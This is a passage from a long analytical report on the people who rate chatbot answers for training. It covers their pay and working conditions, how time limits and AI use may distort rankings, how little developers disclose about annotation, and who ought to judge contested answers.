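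The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. It found that workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Sama said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows roughly two to four minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. All four workers said the material had scarred them mentally. Sama stopped the work in early 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

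People who rate chatbots can come across similar material. Dawn describes lawsuits in which workers say Scale AI made them talk to a chatbot about suicide and murder. Scale AI replied that it always warns workers about such topics and lets them stop at any time. In the American survey, 70% of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused.

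### What the work pays

Raters' pay differs substantially between Kenya and the United States, and between general raters and experts. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the current hourly rates that platforms advertise, and covered 3,988 open roles on 4 December 2026.

| Work | Place | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text, 2021–22 | Kenya | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Perrigo, from documents and interviews |
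| Small tasks on five platforms, 2025 | Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn, from one worker |
| Data work of all kinds, 2025 | United States | Median of $15 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, from a survey |
| General raters at GlobalLogic, 2025 | United States | From $16 an hour | Fraizer |
| Super raters at GlobalLogic, 2025 | United States | $20 an hour or more | Fraizer |
| Experts at Outlier, 2025 | Various countries | $30 to $50 an hour | Dawn, from job listings |
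| Law, medicine and finance, December 2026 | Roles open to US residents | $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs, from advertisements |

Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the field. Volga Partners advertised a median of $24 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance, while Surge AI advertised $300. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. These are advertised rates, not earnings, and a job board benefits from figures that attract applicants.

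Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. Two-thirds of the workers in the American survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. For the median worker, who had 29 paid hours a week, three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce a $15 hourly rate to about $13.60, and eight would reduce it to under $12. Just over half of the workers said they received no pay for taking the tests that qualify them for a job.

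### Who supplied the evidence

Much of the evidence about working conditions comes from organisations with an interest in the matter. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) presented its survey as showing that the poor conditions of data workers in the Global South are also widespread in the United States. A survey of 160 people can't establish that, particularly one that relied on volunteers. The union and TechEquity tried out the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through networks of workers, so people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The respondents included technical writers and search-result raters as well as chatbot raters.

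Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describes 31% as "nearly a quarter". The 15 interviews are more useful than the percentages because they describe particular practices in enough detail for others to check.

Mushro, who is affiliated with the annotation vendor Sapien AI, surveyed 30 Latin American workers, recruiting them partly by asking participants to share the survey. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. That figure may be based on fewer than 30 answers, because some of the study's other percentages don't correspond to any whole number of people out of 30.

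Scale AI commissioned the Oxford Economics study, which found that many annotators saw the work as a step towards a better career. Combs points out that Scale AI has reportedly settled lawsuits alleging that it underpaid workers and misclassified them as contractors. Companies like Scale AI also stood to gain from a possible federal rule change that would make it easier to use contract workers. They therefore have reason to present annotation as flexible work that people choose.

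Respondents to the union's survey valued working from home at hours that suited them, and about a third had a disability. The conditions are worse for workers who have no other income. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research on European data workers that included 137 interviews. It reports that about 8% depended entirely on the work and suffered most from its conditions. In the American survey, 45% had no other job.

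GlobalLogic's raters are unusually well documented, partly because they tried to organise. Fraizer, writing for the progressive magazine The Nation, interviewed workers involved in the organising campaign and reviewed recordings of meetings. In January 2025 union members used the company's chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned using the channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, a super rater who had helped distribute the survey, complained to Hitachi and lost his job soon afterwards. Fortune (2025) covered a legal complaint about the new policy.

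GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters when the survey went out and about 1,400 by May. The news agency AFP reports that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September, after several workers complained about differences in pay. The timing doesn't prove that the complaints led to the dismissals. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

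### How conditions could change a ranking

These sources contain much more about working conditions than about their effect on rankings, because nobody in them compared ratings given under different conditions. Some effects on raters' behaviour are documented, at least by the raters themselves, but the effects on chatbots are mostly inferred.

In the American survey, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, workers who exceeded the maximum time received no pay.

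Reading two 600-word answers takes five minutes at 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for adults. A rater in a hurry would probably rely on what is visible at a glance, such as length, layout and a confident tone. If an answer about the police budget summarised one side unfairly in its fourth paragraph, the rater might well miss it. Skipping tasks could also distort the data, since the longest and most complicated answers would go to whoever was willing to rush them.

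Unclear quality scores may encourage raters to guess what the company wants. Only 14% of the American workers found the criteria for staying in good standing completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. GlobalLogic expected some of its workers to maintain 97% accuracy, which may be reasonable for factual questions. But InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a rater judged against another rater's choices would fall far short of 97%. On comparisons like those, a rater could meet the target only by learning to predict the company's answers. It is unclear whether GlobalLogic applied the target to contested questions.

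Rules about talking to colleagues could affect rankings too. InstructGPT's raters could raise hard cases in a shared chat room, but Fraizer reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic could no longer ask each other too many questions. The restriction might make their judgements more independent, but it might also leave each of them to interpret vague instructions alone.

Some raters also have to judge subjects they don't understand. In December 2024 Google reportedly told GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. AWU-CWA and TechEquity add that Google encouraged raters to judge the parts they did understand. One rater recognised that a model was wrong to claim that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. Someone without that knowledge could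 have judged only whether the answer was clear and well organised, and might have given it a high rating. No one has shown how the rule change affected Gemini.

A vendor could measure some of these effects fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign raters either two or ten minutes for the same pairs of answers, then train a reward model on each group's rankings. If both models gave similar scores to new answers about policing or diets, the time limit would matter less than the workers' complaints suggest.

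### Raters who use AI

Some raters also save time by using AI. In reporting separate from the article on Project Lily, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who said reviewers may not use AI in their work. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using it. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

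The people who check raters' work have internal instructions not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks completed very quickly. The first two signs appear only in written work. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on that answer leaves no text to check, so companies probably catch AI-written critiques more easily than AI-made rankings.

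Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that GlobalLogic's managers told raters to ask Gemini about things they didn't know rather than spend an hour on research. Gemini would then have helped judge the data used to improve Google's own models.

When a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the developer pays for a human preference but unknowingly gets AI feedback. That could change the values in the data, since the models that Buyl and colleagues tested often ranked principles differently from human raters. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to repeat its mistakes, so their errors won't partly cancel out the way independent raters' errors do. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time", but there is no reliable count, so the effect on ChatGPT could range from negligible to substantial.

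A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share of the vote falls to 77%. If one in ten deliberately chooses the answer they consider worse, it falls to 74%. Sabotage lowers A's share twice as much as random choice, but A still wins easily. The contractor doubted that their own choices made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating. A bad vote matters more when only one person judges each pair, as with most of InstructGPT's data.

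### How many hours does it take?

Public information is not enough to work out how much human rating goes into a current chatbot, but an older model gives some idea of the scale. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. The table shows how long these comparisons would have taken under different assumptions, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Assumed time per comparison | Total hours | Working years |
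|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 1,900 | About 1 |
| 3 minutes | 70,000 | 35 |
| 10 minutes | About 233,000 | About 117 |

Three to ten minutes seems a reasonable guess for the time it takes to read and compare two chatbot answers. The contractors who judged video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds per pair. At that speed, one person could have done all of Meta's comparisons in a year. But Meta's raters had to write the prompts and read text, so they must have taken much longer.

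At $15 an hour, the 70,000 to 233,000 hours would come to about $1 million to $3.5 million in wages, before the vendor's share. These figures leave out the time raters spent on training, tests and waiting for work, and any comparisons Meta discarded.

The total for a newer model could be much higher or lower. If 10,000 contractors each worked 29 hours, the median week in the American survey, they would work 290,000 hours in one week, more than the highest estimate for Llama 2. But the document that Cox describes doesn't include their hours, and contractors on these projects may spend much of their time writing answers or checking other people's work. AI feedback may also have replaced many human comparisons. Even a rough estimate for the latest commercial models would require knowing how many comparisons people made, how long each took, how many people judged each pair and what share of the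 judgements came from AI.

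## Why do developers disclose so little about annotation?

The estimate of rating hours relied on a 2023 model because developers have published little about annotation since then. In 2022 OpenAI described how it chose its InstructGPT raters, how often they agreed and what instructions they got. Few developers now publish anything comparable about their main chatbots, although some explain why they withhold it.

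### How much do companies publish?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their main AI model. A team from Stanford and other universities awards one point for each of 100 kinds of information. The average score rose from 37 in 2023, the index's first year, to 58 in 2024. It fell to just under 41 in 2025, when the team scored 13 companies (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

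Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. It also added four companies, all of which scored below average. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, including Meta (from 60 to 31), Mistral (55 to 18) and OpenAI (49 to 35).

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. NVIDIA declined, although it documents its Nemotron models unusually well. One company told the team it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

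Three of the 100 indicators deal with the people who create or annotate training data, including those who rank answers:

- who supplies the company's largest sets of new human-made data
- what instructions these people get
- what they earn, where they live and what protections they have

The index used to have a separate group of indicators on data labour, one of which, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays. The 2025 edition combines pay, location and protections in a single indicator, so a company that publishes its pay rates but not its raters' countries gets no point. As a result, the indicator doesn't show partial disclosure and is hard to compare with earlier years.

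The three labour indicators now belong to a group of twelve on how companies acquire data. IBM earned all twelve points, AI21 Labs eleven and Writer seven, while no other company earned more than four. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none, and OpenAI's one point and Google's four were for other indicators. At least five of the 13 companies, including the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, therefore scored zero on all three labour indicators. In 2024 Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data, but in 2025 it did not.

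A high score can also mean there was little to disclose. In 2024, several companies gave new information about data labour by reporting that they used none. A company can also earn all three points without publishing how many raters it used, how long they worked, how many judged each pair or how it combined their votes, because the index doesn't cover these details.

### Three disclosures compared

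In 2025, OpenAI submitted a report on o3 to the index, and Google submitted one on Gemini 2.5. The index team published them with its scores as Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report*. The table compares them with a dataset of human rankings that NVIDIA released the same year, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | NVIDIA, HelpSteer3-Preference |
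|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | Not asked, not given | Not asked, not given | Over 6,400 |
| Hours worked | Not asked, not given | Not asked, not given | Not given |
| Pay | "Not disclosed" | A principle: above the local living wage | How the vendors set pay, but no rate |
| Countries | "Not disclosed" | Not given | 77 countries and regions, with shares |
| Vendors | "Not disclosed" | Withheld for safety and security reasons | Scale AI and Translated |
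| Guidelines | "Not disclosed" | A principle: give workers verified instructions | Printed in an appendix |

OpenAI's report mentions raters only in a list of data sources, as "human trainers", much like its card for GPT-5.

Google's answers are longer but hardly more informative. Asked what instructions it gives annotators, Google cites guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, that companies should give workers verified instructions. On pay, it cites the same group's advice to pay everyone above the local living wage. Outsiders can't check whether Google follows this advice without knowing what its raters earn and where they live. Google discloses more about the synthetic data used to train Gemini than about its annotators, including which of its models generated the data and what it used the data for.

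NVIDIA's fuller disclosure about its dataset lets outsiders estimate how much work raters did and see where they were based. The dataset contains 40,476 items, each judged by three to five people, so the raters made at least 120,000 judgements, an average of roughly 20 to 30 each. About 85% of those who judged general questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada. A different pool judged programming questions, with 25% of raters in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

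The paper also explains how NVIDIA handled disagreement. For each item, its researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped the item if even these were far apart. If three of five raters prefer answer A and two prefer B, the filter removes the two dissenters and records a unanimous preference for A. If only three people rate the item and split two to one, with equally strong preferences, the filter drops the item. The researchers calculated the paper's figure for agreement between raters, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, after this filtering, so it is a poor measure of how often the raters originally agreed.

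Naming the vendors was also useful. Scale AI's raters often said that one answer was clearly better, while Translated's raters, who judged the questions in other languages, more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier. A vendor's habits could affect what a reward model learns, and outsiders can investigate this only if they know which vendor did the work.

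Even this paper, however, gives no pay figures. Scale AI's rates depend on the project, the skills it needs and local living costs, and are "transparently listed" on the company's platform, which raters can see but readers of the paper can't. Translated's raters earn at least their local minimum wage. No single rate would cover 77 countries, but NVIDIA could have given a range for the largest few in a line or two.

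### Researchers leave things out too

Researchers, like companies, disclose little about annotation. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language-technology conferences and in one journal. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract what each paper reported.

| Information | Share of tasks that report it |
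|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, released to readers | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also say that pay and demographic details are substantially underreported. They coded another 72 tasks by hand to test the model and found no report of the annotators' political orientation in any of them. This omission matters much more for judging hate speech or political stance than for labelling grammar.

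Gemini matched the hand-coded answers about 80% of the time, as often as two human coders agreed with each other. The coders had particular trouble judging recruitment and whether guidelines were available, because papers often describe both vaguely. The figures of 90.4% and 34.1% are therefore less certain than they look.

These rates don't show what companies do. The researchers selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, which probably makes reporting look better than it is in the field as a whole. The papers also went through peer review, which a company can skip when it releases a chatbot, and since 2022 the conferences have asked authors to complete a checklist that covers annotation. Many of the tasks were also unrelated to ranking chatbot answers.

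The audit still helps explain why companies disclose so little. Academics seldom have a commercial reason to hide their guidelines, yet they released them for only about a third of tasks. Companies probably also withhold some information out of habit and because nobody insists on disclosure. The checklist doesn't seem to have helped much. Reporting was already improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain.

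### The reasons companies give

Habit can't explain why companies refuse when the index team asks them directly. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same reason, that the information is proprietary and the company withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This blanket reason doesn't explain what a competitor could do with, for example, the average pay of a rater.

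Some evidence suggests that companies worry about what annotation work reveals. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google, which had reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, quickly said it would stop using the vendor. According to Silva's article for the Dutch research group SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Google reportedly wanted to keep Meta from learning about its strategy, priorities and data. This concern is reasonable, because a competitor that saw a large order for comparisons of medical answers, for example, would know what Google planned to improve next.

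That is a good argument for keeping current prompts and unreleased guidelines secret, but a poor one for not disclosing annotators' pay or countries. Vendors' names are also hard to keep secret. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used, but Silva identified, from public sources alone, 30 vendors working for those three companies, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amazon appears to have used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each, which would mean that at least nine worked for more than one of these competitors.

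IBM earned all twelve points for data acquisition, which shows that a company can disclose much more and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers have more reason than ordinary users to ask how a model was built. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon, which the index also classes as business-focused, earned only two points.

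Google mainly cites security, saying that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers a "roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating the data. Rankings could be manipulated this way, since someone who knew which vendor Google used could apply for a job there and deliberately choose the worse answers. But vendors advertise for raters, so an attacker hardly needs Google's help to find them, and a table of average pay by country would be of little use. Google and Anthropic both disclose enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point for it. If they can safely describe those measures in general terms, they could probably do the same for their raters.

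### Reasons that companies don't give

Developers might disclose little about raters' pay because they don't know it, having hired the raters through several layers of vendors and staffing firms. This explanation is mostly an inference, and the index makes it less convincing, because a developer can earn the point for labour practices by saying that it doesn't know them, and neither OpenAI nor Google did so. Large clients could also require vendors to tell them. Silva reports that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. If a client that important doesn't know what raters earn, it probably hasn't insisted on finding out.

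Confidentiality agreements are better documented, but they explain why raters and vendors say little, rather than why developers do. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends annotation vendors that it has screened for security, including whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that it also screens them for working conditions. Such agreements help to explain why guidelines reach the public through leaks. They usually protect the client, though, and a client can publish its own guidelines. A vendor may insist on keeping its prices confidential, but the index generally gives credit to a company that says clearly that a contract forbids disclosure.

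Companies may also fear bad publicity and legal claims. The evidence is circumstantial, since a company is unlikely to give this as a reason. When data workers took Google and Meta to court, both companies denied responsibility as employers. If a developer published time limits, pay rates and detailed instructions for its vendors' staff, the workers' lawyers could use them as evidence that it controlled the work. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

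Disclosure could also embarrass developers and draw them into disputes over raters' pay and working conditions. The Fairwork project, which rates working conditions on digital platforms, has assessed four of the 30 vendors. All four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Scale AI called the project's evaluation too subjective, and Appen said it had since introduced new pay rates to ensure that everyone earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage.

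A more practical obstacle is that nobody has agreed on what to count. Meta reported comparisons for Llama 2, while NVIDIA reported annotators and items, and none of these figures shows how long the work took. For the index, companies are asked to name their five largest sources of human-made data "by volume", with some freedom in how they rank them. Google cites the lack of a standard method as a reason for not reporting its environmental impact, but doesn't make this argument about annotation. The lack of a common unit might make a company reluctant to publish hours, but it can't explain why companies don't disclose which countries annotators work in or what guidelines they follow.

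### When secrecy is justified

Some information about raters should stay private. If a company with 40 raters published a table by nationality, age and religion, colleagues could probably identify several of them. Raters who judge answers about abortion or a government's conduct could face harassment or pressure if identified, especially in countries where the wrong political opinion is dangerous. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for more demographic reporting by collecting sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold.

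The usual remedy is to publish totals and combine small groups. NVIDIA lists raters' countries as percentages for each of its four pools and shows any share below 0.05% as 0.0. With more than 6,400 raters, such a table identifies nobody. A company with 40 raters would have to use much broader categories.

People could also exploit what developers disclose. Raters who knew the gold labels could pass the tests without reading the chatbot's answers. A campaign group could word its requests to suit the rules, and someone seeking dangerous information could look for cases the rules don't cover. These are good reasons to keep gold labels and detailed rules about weapons or hacking secret, but they apply less to guidelines on political neutrality. A campaign group might use those guidelines to get a more favourable answer, but its opponents could read them too and complain if the rules were unfair.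 OpenAI already publishes its Model Spec, so it has accepted some of this risk.

If information is too sensitive to publish, a company could show it to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to rely on the auditor's judgement, which is worse than seeing the guidelines but better than relying on the company's.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training data, using a template from the European Commission. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they will comply with the Act. Of the 13 companies in the index, seven have signed it in full, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI has signed part of it, and Meta is among the five that haven't signed.

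Rankings are training data, so a summary could mention that a company used them. But Wan and colleagues describe no duty to publish raters' pay, hours or guidelines, and say that the Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. The code, which one of them helped to write, asks companies to document various matters but only encourages them to consider publishing the documents. The debate about the summaries has also centred on groups other than raters. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, say that the summaries matter to publishers and other copyright holders, privacy watchdogs and researchers, but don't mention raters.

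Even the existing disclosure duty had little effect at first. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published only a paragraph or two about their training data alongside other documentation. The researchers reviewed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and passed four. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed, while Swiss AI's for Apertus got top marks. Small teams managed to write good summaries, so the work involved is a poor excuse for large companies.

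At the time, however, the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rule, and penalties were only due to apply from 2 August 2026. The March findings show how companies treated the rule before they could be fined for breaking it, and companies may behave differently once they can be.

Other rules do little to require disclosure. The US guidance on federal purchases of language models doesn't mention raters. Silva suggests that the EU's directive on supply-chain due diligence could eventually help, although lawmakers have weakened it. Silva also suggests that a binding agreement on platform work, under discussion at the International Labour Organization, could set minimum standards. Both are mainly about how companies treat workers, so a company could comply without publishing what it tells raters about neutrality.

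Companies can stay silent because they have no legal duty to disclose, but this does not explain why they want to. The index scores suggest that they have a choice, since IBM earned every point on data acquisition and Mistral earned none.

### What a minimal disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure could be short. The index includes sample answers for companies to copy, and the one for labour practices is two sentences long. It describes an imaginary in-house team in the United States that earns $20 an hour, and a vendor whose workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month and have protections against toxic content. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how they trained annotators and controlled quality, the number of annotators and items, and how many people judged each item. For subjective topics, they add annotators' age, gender, nationality and political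 orientation.

Neither list includes how long the work took or how much of the judging was done by AI. The table below combines them and adds these and a few other details relevant to contested questions. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Example of an answer | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3,000 people at two named vendors: 45% in the US, 30% in the Philippines, 25% elsewhere | Whether one country or vendor dominates |
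| Amount of work | 500,000 pairs, two raters for each, six minutes per judgement on average | The total time: 100,000 hours |
| Pay | $18–25 an hour in the US and $4–7 in the Philippines; no pay for waiting time | Whether pay meets a local living wage |
| Instructions | The full guidelines on political and moral topics, and whether raters apply company policy or their own view | Whether a political lean could come from the company |
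| Selection | 12% of candidates failed a test against gold labels, which left out contested topics | Whether screening removed opinions as well as careless work |
| Disagreement | Every vote kept; raters agreed on 61% of political pairs before any filtering | Whether the data hides a divided pool |
| AI feedback | A model judged a further 1.2 million pairs using published principles | How much of the judging people did |
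| Raters' views | Results of a voluntary, anonymous survey on politics, age and education, with small groups combined | Whether the pool leans to one side |

The developer or its vendors should already have most of this information, because they need it to run the project and pay people. Only the survey would require new work, and OpenAI ran a short one for InstructGPT. Developers could publish the figures some months after a model's release, when competitors would learn less from them. Readers would still have to trust the numbers, but an auditor could check many of them against contracts, invoices and rating software records.

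## Whose judgements should count?

Such a disclosure would let outsiders see whose judgements a company had used, but not whether it had asked the right people. Supporters and opponents of abortion will rarely agree on what a chatbot should say about it, but they may agree on a fair way to decide, just as people who vote for opposing parties usually accept the result of an election.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that finding principles people can endorse on reflection, despite their different moral beliefs, matters more than finding the true moral theory and building it into machines. Learning from human behaviour doesn't remove the need for such principles, because a developer still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out people who behave terribly. People can also be mistaken, so even a complete record of their choices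 wouldn't show how a chatbot ought to behave.

Gabriel discusses three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already support, each for their own reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

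But people disagree about procedures too, especially when they can see who will win. In the earlier 51–49 example, the partisan reply won under pairwise majority voting and the balanced one won under the Borda count, so each camp had a reason to call a different rule fair. The veil of ignorance would help, since people who didn't know which camp they belonged to would want a result they could accept either way, but nobody can actually vote without that knowledge. By Gabriel's argument, it still matters who picked the judges, whether the company has to follow their decisions, and who can challenge the result, as well as whether they judge well.

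### The company and its experts

A company can claim the right to decide because it is the one that customers, regulators and courts can hold responsible. It can also see things that individual raters can't, such as how millions of people use a feature or where two rules conflict. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the rules for its models' behaviour or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version.

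Nobody outside OpenAI picked these people, and outsiders can't overrule them. The company also has its own interests. One of the three goals in the Spec's preamble is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which might lead the company to avoid a fair answer because it would anger a government. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models, with little opportunity for the public to weigh in.

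Subject experts' judgements should count for more on questions of fact. A dietitian knows whether 600 calories a day is dangerous, and most people don't. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, point out that when raters compare answers to scientific questions, they may prefer short, simple ones, which would teach the model to oversimplify. They ask whether raters should have to meet some minimum standard of competence.

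Expertise helps less when someone has to weigh one good against another. González Barman and colleagues cite the coronavirus pandemic, when social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped to expose an excessive focus on health at the expense of concerns such as social justice. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a ban on visitors would prevent, but has no special knowledge of how much a resident's last months with family are worth. Whoever picks the experts can also influence the result. A panel of police chiefs and a panel of criminologists might well judge an answer about police budgets differently. In practice the company or its vendor picks the experts, and it can ignore their advice.

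### Asking the public

A representative sample avoids some of these problems, because no expert or executive has to claim special insight into other people's values. Several projects have tried to involve a wider public. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) collected judgements of chatbot answers and published them for other researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people about the rules for their chatbots. Anthropic's project with the Collective Intelligence Project produced the *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec.

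| Project | Who took part | What they did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the US and UK censuses | Answered a survey about themselves, then talked to chatbots and scored the answers | A public dataset that links each score to the person's survey |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chose the best of four answers, mostly in languages other than English | A public dataset of 233,319 comparisons |
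| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region | Voted on rules for a chatbot or added their own | An experimental model trained on the public's rules |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices | Some changes to the Model Spec |

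PRISM gives the best evidence that it matters who judges. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. They scored answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale, with no guidelines on what made an answer good.

Kirk and colleagues used the scores to simulate letting different groups choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American and British samples, found the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those picked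 by representative groups of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off, which a company looking only at the average would have missed.

No model suited everyone. When Americans saw the most popular one alongside three others, they preferred it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may have been about style, since the researchers limited the models' answers to about 50 words and people disliked refusals and certain kinds of formatting. The simulation also had people choose between finished models, so it doesn't show how much the choice of raters would change a model during training.

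Consulting more people does not have to be expensive. PRISM paid each participant £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work, and wages for the whole project came to roughly £15,000. A commercial developer would need many more comparisons, but it could afford a project of this size for its contested prompts.

Kirk and colleagues still call this kind of participation "thin". The people whose feedback RLHF relies on don't usually share in the profits, and PRISM's participants had no say over what developers did with their scores. The sample also consisted of English speakers from a crowdwork site and leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

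### The answers on offer

As in the police budget example, even a perfectly representative group can choose only among the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, point out that if a model gives four secular replies to a message about a loss, the rankings will not show that anyone wanted a religious one.

To find out how common this is, they separately surveyed 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Participants saw everyday prompts, each with a default answer from Meta's Llama and three answers the researchers had chosen to reflect different values. Most of these differed on one of two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts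 and placed their answers on the same scales.

People's choices varied widely in every country. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models showed a weaker form of the same bias in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The 41% is a rough figure. It counts everyone whose score on both scales was at least as high as the lowest score of any model, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. People's scores also rest on few choices, because each person saw only 20 prompts, about seven of which would have concerned each scale. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the researchers' three answers, about one person in four would have scored more than 0.2 away from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent variety among people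 is therefore probably noise.

The lack of variety among the models' answers is harder to dismiss. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of prompts got at least one traditional answer, and 30% got at least one that favoured security. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers learned to favour whichever values the researchers rewarded, while those trained on ordinary answers barely changed. Zhang and colleagues used the diverse-values instruction to produce most of the answers for Community Alignment, and had at least ten people judge the answers to each of 2,582 prompts so that others could study disagreement.

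These results also weaken a common defence of letting companies decide, which is that dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor. Switching doesn't help much if all the competitors give answers that reflect similar values.

### What companies did with public input

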